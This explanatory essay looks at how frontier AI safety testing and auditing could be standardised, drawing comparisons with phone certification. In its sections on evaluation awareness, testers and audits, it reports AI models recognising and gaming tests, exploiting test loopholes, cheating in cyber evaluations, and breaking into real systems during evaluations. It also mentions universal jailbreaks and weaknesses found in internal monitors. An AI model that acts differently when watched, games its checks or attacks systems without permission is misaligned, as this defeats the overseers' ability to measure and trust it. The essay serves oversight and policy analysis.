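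Companies also have influence in JTC 21, even though it is a formal committee with national votes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies and consultancies and 9% from civil society. By this measure JTC 21 is much less corporate than 3GPP, but more of the harm from a weak AI safety standard would fall on people outside the industry than with a weak telecom standard. The count doesn't show who wrote the text or whether the companies agreed with each other.

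The founders can reply that they know frontier models better than anyone else. Their staff have built the models, seen them fail and learned to bring out abilities that an outsider might miss. Hassabis therefore wants developers to help with the first tests, but also wants the body to become technically independent of them. A standards body that ignored developers' knowledge would probably write poor tests.

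But the developers aren't the only experts. Independent specialists wrote the EU's code, and developers were one of many groups that commented. Li's list of possible scientific advisers to the authority includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises the US government's testing centre. Knowing how to measure a dangerous ability also doesn't settle how much danger the public should accept or which companies the rules should cover, and the founders have a commercial interest in both questions.

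In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the US Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. In their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they called for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, asked the federal securities regulator to consider standards requiring yearly independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange can normally impose such rules only on its listed companies, so the proposal would reach few frontier developers unless larger exchanges copied it.

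## Can a frontier model be tested as a phone is?

Testers can use only some phone-testing methods on a frontier model. They can keep the set-up fixed, ask a question thousands of times and count the failures. But the most important safety requirements are hard to turn into pass limits, and finding no failures is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do. Developers also replace models faster than anyone could finish a long trial.

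### From "serious help" to a test case

Suppose a 3GPP-style specification stated that a frontier model shall not give serious help with a biological weapon. "Serious help" has no unit, so the testers would have to define it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, advises writing down such a definition before choosing a test. NAAIMES, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

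One way to define help is to compare people who have the model with people who don't, in what evaluators call a human uplift study. The draft below uses this kind of study and is shown next to the phone's power test. The figures for the model are illustrative.

| Part | Phone: maximum power | Model: help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A network simulator, with fixed temperature and voltage | Two groups of volunteers with basic biology training. One has the internet, the other has the internet and the model with its safeguards off |
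| Task | Transmit a signal | Finish a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, within a fixed number of days |
| Elicitation | The simulator orders the phone to raise its power to the maximum | Specialists tune the prompts and tools beforehand and train the volunteers to use them |
| Scoring | Average power over at least one millisecond | Biologists judge success without knowing who had the model |
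| Pass limit | A reading within 23 dBm ± 2.7 dB | 95% confidence that the model raises the success rate by less than 5 percentage points |

A laboratory could run this test, but it would need many volunteers. Suppose 5% of them succeed with the internet alone and the model gives no help. For this harmless model to have an 80% chance of passing, the laboratory needs (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235 people in each group. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of a pass. The limit is also loose, since it permits a model that raises the success rate from 5% to 9%, almost double. A stricter limit of one percentage point would take 25 times as many people, almost 5,900 in each group.

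Even with more volunteers, the test would still rely on somebody's judgment about whether success at a harmless task predicts success with a weapon. A laboratory can check a power meter against a reference source, but it cannot lawfully check this judgment directly.

Under the draft, testers switch the safeguards off to measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats the strength of the safeguards as a separate claim that needs its own test. A model that failed the draft's test might still be safe to release if its filters reliably stopped the dangerous answers.

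Elicitation is harder to specify for a model than for a phone. A phone's power reaches a maximum and stays there, but a model's performance may keep rising for as long as testers give it more compute. OpenAI cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models attacked a simulated computer network. The institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million tokens. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. A safety requirement needs an upper bound, so a standard would have to set a token limit and accept that an attacker who exceeds it might get more out of the model.

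### When several institutes ran the same test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute measured 96.4% correct, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams then compared their code and logs and traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

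The institutes deliberately prompted the model differently on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The British institute gave basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, tuned its instructions to the test and got 82.7. With a pass mark of 80, only the American institute would have passed the model. None of the three had made a mistake, so a standard would have to specify how much tuning to do.

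The network's later exercises turned to safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers one that tested how well models' safeguards held up in different languages. In 2025 the institutes tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which the teams ran in nine languages. In one task, a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. The larger of the two models, which the report does not name, behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the smaller on about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise were around 99%, but it used conversations instead of agent tasks, and the models and topics were different.

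People and two AI judges marked every run. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other too. Some tasks didn't make clear what counted as safe, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Singapore and South Korea looked further into leaks during ordinary use in a follow-up, and SG AISI and KR AISI (2026) cite differing opinions about a task and its context as one reason human and automated verdicts diverge.

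An agent could also pass for the wrong reason. Both models were better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In another part of the exercise, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two openly released models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and deliberately varied the set-up one setting at a time.

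| Change | Effect on the two models |
|---|---|
| More randomness in the choice of words | One model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by 39%, while the other's changed little |
| Twice the token budget | Almost no additional successes |
| Different instructions about how to reason | No significant effect |
| One of the main tools removed | Slightly lower scores, but many times more tokens on the easier puzzles |

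The number of attempts also mattered. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but failed them on others, so two laboratories that ran each puzzle once could easily have reached different verdicts. After about five attempts, more repetition did little to reduce the uncertainty.

Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. AI testers would need a rule like PTCRB's for deciding whether the test or the product caused a failure.

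### Right once or right every time

Whether a model passes a test also depends on how many correct answers in a row the test requires. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Under a stricter rule, a model passed a group only if it got all four variants right on four tries each. The same five models averaged 86% under that rule.

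If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would pass 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and the rest from questions it got right on some tries. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. A tester who happened to pick one of those three would have missed the problem.

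Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so their figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The gap between the two rules still matters for a standard, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single tries and 63% under the stricter rule, and a developer could truthfully advertise either number. Grading was much easier here than in the agent exercise because most answers were short and factual. A second AI model found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible.

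### How many clean trials are enough?

A standard for dangerous requests would presumably allow far fewer failures. Suppose a model may give a prohibited answer at most once in 10,000 requests, and testers see no failures in *n* trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can rule out *p* with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

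(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives nearly the right answer for a phone's receiver, where 3 ÷ 0.075 is 40 blocks and the exact figure is 39. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If they see one failure, they need more:

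| Permitted failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The first row corresponds to the limit in xAI's 2025 framework, which a laboratory could check in an afternoon. Software can also send 30,000 requests, but making them independent is harder. If testers send 300 requests 100 times each, and the model treats a given request the same way every time, the 30,000 results amount to only 300 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 1%. The clustering in Humanity's First Exam suggests that this is a real risk. Testers would need thousands of requests that differ in more than their wording.

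Grading errors raise the number further. If an AI judge misses one prohibited answer in five, the testers need 37,500 clean trials to support the same claim. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, people have to read about 300 false alarms in every 30,000 results.

### Attackers don't choose at random

The rule of three assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. This is reasonable for radio noise, which doesn't adapt to a phone's design. But an attacker who gets a refusal rewords the request, keeps whatever works and can pass it on to others. Even an unskilled attacker could get past a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by running a program that makes 30,000 independent attempts. By the same calculation that underlies the rule of three, the program has a 95% chance of at least one success.

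Skilled attackers need far fewer attempts. Experts from Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI reports that it worked across the malicious requests the company had supplied for the test. The experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that applied the method automatically. The failure rate for anyone who knows such a method may be close to 100%, however low it was in a random sample.

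A standard could specify the attacker instead of a failure rate. It might require that five experts with a stated budget, 200 working hours and the same access as an ordinary customer find no universal jailbreak. OpenAI recommends matching the attack to the threat in this way, because an attack that is too weak hides the danger and too large a budget can exaggerate it. A pass would mean that one team found no universal jailbreak in the time it had, and a different team might find one the following week. Two laboratories could follow the same procedure and get different results because one had hired better attackers.

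### How long would a certificate last?

Frontier models change so often that a certificate tied to one version, as a phone's is, would soon be out of date. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November results came out after that. Google had also retired one of the models used to choose the questions and sent its users to a successor. A laboratory that spent four months on a trial with volunteers might report results for a model that few people still used.

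A developer could at least record a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters to prove which model a laboratory had tested, much as PTCRB requires a phone's software to match the certified version bit for bit. But the same parameters can give different results. NAAIMES warns that companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the parameters less precisely. Results also vary with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63.1% of the question groups in Humanity's First Exam at low effort and 80.5% at high. A certificate would therefore have to list the settings, tools and filters as well as the model.

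The filters around a model are separate software, like the apps on a phone, so a laboratory could retest them without retesting the model. Further training changes the model itself, and training aimed at one behaviour may also change others.

A sensible rule might be to run automated tests on every new version and repeat the expensive trial only when the scores rise by a set amount. NAAIMES likewise suggests using automated evaluations for screening, with periodic human review. The rule would miss dangers that the automated tests don't measure, which is another reason to choose carefully what they measure.

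### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Someone could program a phone to recognise the laboratory's simulator, but an inspector might find the code. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

In the 2025 agent exercise, the testers found at least seven signs of this among 312 English runs. One agent applied for a US Social Security number under an invented identity, then described the task as an exercise with a fictional character. Seah and colleagues blame many of these cases on unrealistic tools, and recommend tools that work like real ones.

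A 2026 test produced a much higher figure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, so it showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness in 52% of the samples, and in none from the comparison versions. The two figures come from different models and methods, so they don't show how fast awareness is growing.

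A model that recognises a test and behaves well may still behave badly in ordinary use. Testers could discard every run in which the model shows signs of awareness, but if 52% of runs did, they would need 62,500 runs to keep 30,000. They would also miss runs in which the model recognised the test without saying so. NAAIMES notes that this may happen and that researchers are still working out how to measure it. For now, it asks evaluators to report any awareness they observe and discuss how it might affect the results. That is useful for a report, but a certification scheme has to decide whether the model passes or fails.

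### Why some questions have to stay secret

A manufacturer that adjusts its phone until it passes 3GPP's public tests has usually made a better phone, but a model trained on an AI test's questions may have learned only the answers. This can happen by accident when developers collect training text from the internet that includes published questions. Some questions would also be dangerous to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for open methods but would withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. These include hazardous biological data and insights into jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

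Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that had already passed a check with human volunteers, and threw out 115 for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. A developer that failed a secret test would want to know whether it had errors like these, but outsiders could not check.

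Their solution was to publish 112 of the final 544 questions and keep the other 432 private. They chose the public ones so that the models ranked in nearly the same order on them as on the full set. A safety standard could also publish a representative part of its test, along with its scoring rules, and have independent reviewers check the private part.

The private questions would not stay private for ever. When testers send them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer receives them, so the standard would need rules on whether the developer may keep them. The standards body would also have to replace questions regularly, and a new set might be harder or easier. METR dealt with a similar problem when it expanded its tasks and changed its testing software. It announced the change and retested models under the new set-up, so readers could still compare them.

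### What testers could standardise now

Standards bodies could agree on how to report a test long before they agree on what counts as a pass. Besides the tested system, its tools and the elicitation methods, OpenAI wants reports to state, as far as security allows:

- what claim the test is meant to support;
- what kind of tasks it contains;
- which settings and safeguards were in place;
- how much computing, time and money the testers allowed, and how many attempts;
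- how they checked for problems such as leaked questions, refusals and evaluation awareness.

One of METR's results shows why the checks belong in the report. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded cases in which the model had scored by exploiting a loophole in the test. Readers would judge the model very differently depending on which number they saw.

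OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and some of its proposals reflect this, such as asking evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own product. But the proposals would expose weak testing of any company's models, and they agree closely with the institutes' advice. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact code and all settings. Evaluators should also develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. A small laboratory could follow most of this advice. *Audit Cards* (2025) had already proposed a standard summary of the context behind an evaluation, partly because the field lacked reporting standards.

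The guide covers automated tests of what models know and can do, but excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies. A safety standard would need most of what the guide leaves out. UK AISI says the institutes plan to agree on further practices, especially for agents.

Narrow tests of safeguards against ordinary misuse are also ready for a common procedure. MLCommons, an industry group known for its speed tests of AI hardware, published such a procedure, AILuminate, in December 2024. The first version sent a chatbot single requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons, and AI models judged the replies. Half of the 24,000 requests were public, for practice, and half were secret, for the official test. Each chatbot received one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade required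 fewer than 0.1% of replies to break the rules, while the others depended on how the chatbot compared with freely available models.

AILuminate's 12,000 secret requests are enough to support its top grade overall. If it divided them evenly, each category would have 1,000, and even a perfect score on weapons would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. The requests also come one at a time from a fixed list, so they don't simulate an attacker who keeps adapting. A standard could adopt such a test for ordinary misuse if the certificate named the model version and the kind of user it covered.

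## Who should test the models and audit the developers?

Accredited laboratories test phones, while 3GPP and the certification forums decide which tests they run. AI has no settled division of this kind. In 2026, developers, government institutes and private evaluators all tested frontier models, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had not decided whether to test them too. The four possible testers have different strengths:

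| | The developer | A government institute | An accredited private body | The standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Can draw on the state's security specialists | Varies, and few people have it | Would have to recruit it, probably from developers |
| Access | Complete | What the developer grants, often with safeguards off | What the developer grants | Could be a condition of membership |
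| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers | Developers, customers or donors | Member companies |
| Secrecy | Nothing has to leave the company | Can handle state secrets, but may withhold details from the public | Depends on the contract, which may let the developer redact findings | Would hold rivals' secrets in one place |
| After a bad result | The developer decides | Can warn the developer and ministers | Can publish, or refuse a certificate | Could refuse a certificate or expel a member |

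### One model, three testers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the first three kinds of testing, although no scheme had accredited the private tester for this work. Before release, OpenAI checked whether the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety framework. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out and stepped up tests of its safeguards. A developer's own tests can therefore produce unwelcome results, but OpenAI had also chosen the definition of "Critical", the tests and the response.

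Irregular, a private security firm, compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in attacks on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models broke in unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI said the result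 supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

A permanent institute can also compare models over time. AISI started in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. According to AISI, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's smaller 32-step network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

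The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. CAISI and AISI tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024. In July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, according to AISI. Developers of closed models cooperate voluntarily, so a company that disliked the findings could withdraw. But an institute can download and test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation.

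State testers also make mistakes. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was Claude Mythos 5 and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In other cases, Claude models broke into real systems because a private evaluation company had misconfigured its test environment. Unlike a badly set up phone test, which gives a wrong reading, a badly set up AI test may lead to an attack on a stranger's computers. Accreditation would therefore have to cover containment as well as accuracy.

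### What METR could see at Anthropic

Testing a model doesn't show whether its developer describes the risks honestly. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, with different access each time. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

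In its next report, in August, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

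Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. A certificate showing only a pass would have left out most of these findings.

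METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix problems in each model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

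Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on the missing evidence. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and publishing research secrets might well make AI development more dangerous. A second evaluator, perhaps a government institute, could read the unredacted material and say whether it agreed with METR.

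The study also showed why someone outside the company should read its internal documents. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, but added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

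In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR may have influenced this decision but had no power to make it.

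Preparing for an outside review can also improve a developer's own checks. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

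### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October 2026, it also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, with office space and company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

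Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar personal ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

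METR is in a better position on money. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and donors had recently committed about $71 million to its work. Its reviews have also been critical, which is some evidence against capture. But METR needs Anthropic's permission for its next review, and a standard could reduce the pressure this creates by guaranteeing access for a fixed period. Personal ties are harder to avoid in a field this small. Audit firms could at least disclose them, rotate staff and keep people with close ties off the relevant audits.

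The November study took about 27 person-weeks to examine one subject at one company. At that rate, examining the EU code's four main risks at five companies twice a year would take about 1,100 person-weeks annually, or 24 people working full time. METR could probably afford that many people, but they would need rare skills, and developers compete to hire people who have them.

An evaluator also becomes a target for anyone who wants developers' secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, and it increased its security spending. It already refers to unreleased models by codenames and limits knowledge of them to the researchers directly involved. A standards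 body that tested every leading model itself would be an even more attractive target because it would hold several developers' secrets.

An AI standards body would also have a conflict of interest if it wrote the tests, ran them and heard the complaints, since acknowledging a faulty test would mean admitting that its own verdicts were wrong. In telecoms, a laboratory that finds a faulty test can report it to the people who wrote it. The AI body could keep this separation by writing the test methods and letting others run the tests.

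### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who will tell them what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

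The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An employee can have good reason to speak to an evaluator and still disclose something that no agreement covers, but a company could use a vague confidentiality rule to punish an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI did not shut METR out altogether. Later that month, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

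A standard could make such disputes less likely by requiring a written agreement, signed before the audit starts, on what staff may tell the auditor and through which channels. Both sides could then refer to the agreement in a dispute. Employees would need a way to speak without their managers present, and the auditor would need the right to report any retaliation to someone outside the company.

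### How deep should an audit go?

An audit can mean a few days of reading documents or months of work inside a company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants auditors to state how much confidence their work justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 covers audits of limited length and access, much like the best outside evaluations that developers already allow. Higher levels require more time and deeper access to the company. At Level 4, auditors check continuously and must be able to detect a developer trying to deceive them, so that states could rely on the result in a treaty.

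The institute recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Grades would help readers distinguish METR's October review, which was based on one internal report, from its November study, which was based on eleven weeks inside the company. Without grades, both would be called "independent reviews". But a grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the developer. A level 3 audit might find serious problems that a less thorough level 1 audit would miss. A developer could still advertise its "level 3 audit" as a mark of quality, so the verdict should always appear next to the grade.

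Assurance levels could also prevent disputes about what auditors missed. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on the developer to supply honest records. If the developer deletes a file before the visit, the auditor could do the agreed work properly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### A process audit and a product test for Anthropic

The two-part design of NESAS, the security scheme for network equipment, would also suit a frontier developer. Anthropic is a convenient example because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists many of the safeguards and procedures on which its safety case depends. Auditors and testers would need at least this evidence:

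| Part | Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Process audit | The internal and public risk reports, with a reason for each difference | Does the public get an accurate account? |
| Process audit | Records of the reviews held before staff may use a new model, including models never released | Does the company follow its own procedure? |
| Process audit | A sample of monitoring alerts and the staff's responses | Does anybody act on a warning? |
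| Process audit | Files on the four break-ins, including the search that missed one | Does the company find and correct its mistakes? |
| Process audit | Private interviews with staff | Does practice match the documents? |
| Product test | A digital fingerprint of the model, with its settings, tools and filters | Which system does the result cover? |
| Product test | Results with safeguards off, with full logs and elicitation methods | What can the model do? |
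| Product test | Attacks by experts on the version customers use | How much misuse do the safeguards stop? |
| Product test | Behaviour in realistic tasks, with any signs of evaluation awareness | What might the model do unasked? |
| Product test | Attempts to get staged misconduct past the internal monitors | How much would the monitors miss? |

The auditors could begin with the company's written policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Auditors could use similar criteria to find what a policy leaves out, but they would need records and interviews to find out whether staff follow the policy.

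The test and the audit also have to cover the same model. A log of the training run that includes the finished model's fingerprint would show that the tested version came from the process the auditors examined. The auditors would have to return more often than every two years, the interval NESAS requires. Anthropic, for example, changed two of its capability thresholds between the previous report and the August one.

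A test just before release would also be too late for some dangers. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before customers can, and METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before deployment does not adequately manage the risk. The process audit should therefore cover models used only internally, and somebody should test the most capable of them.

### What accreditation can establish

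Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, independent of the developer and able to follow a procedure. An accrediting body could examine staff qualifications, check who owns and pays the firm, and inspect its logs and security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, already sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The planned Standards Authority reportedly intends to accredit auditors too.

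Competence is the hardest of these to check, because few AI tests have known answers. An accrediting body could give every applicant the same model, secretly trained to behave badly in certain situations, and see which applicants found the fault. AISI has used a similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. This would expose weak laboratories, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, so a laboratory could pass and still miss accidental faults.

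Accreditation can't show that a test measures the danger it is meant to. If the accepted test for deception mostly detects clumsy deception, twenty accredited laboratories will all pass a skilful deceiver, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. Following the written procedure isn't enough either. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A laboratory that recorded only the scores would have followed its instructions and still counted some of that cheating as skill.

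Some researchers think formal auditing is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing evidence, so other scientists can judge both the developers and the evaluators. Public evidence would also help developers copy each other's best safety methods, and make it harder for them to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

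Her objection applies more to product tests than to process audits. Auditors could already judge whether a private report matches the public one, or whether staff investigated an alert, without a settled science of deception. For tests of dangerous behaviour, accreditation could cover how a laboratory handles models, keeps records and reports its methods, and the certificate could state that nobody has yet validated the test.

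## What would make rival developers adopt and keep common requirements?

A phone that doesn't follow the standard may not connect, but an AI developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model, and may reach customers sooner than a rival that ran the test. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why an agreement on compatibility can last without penalties, while an agreement on safety usually needs them.

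### Two games

In the compatibility game, two manufacturers each choose design A or design B for the same radio link. Each cell lists company 1's payoff first and company 2's second, in arbitrary units.

| | Company 2 chooses A | Company 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Company 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Company 1 prefers A, perhaps because it owns patents on it, and company 2 prefers B. They may argue for months, as the backers of LDPC and polar codes did. Once they settle on A, though, company 2 gets a payoff of 2 by using it and nothing by switching to B alone, and company 1 has even less reason to leave. The agreement is self-enforcing, so the standards body only has to help the companies reach it.

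In the safety game, two AI developers each decide whether to run a costly test before releasing a model.

| | Developer 2 tests | Developer 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer 1 skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

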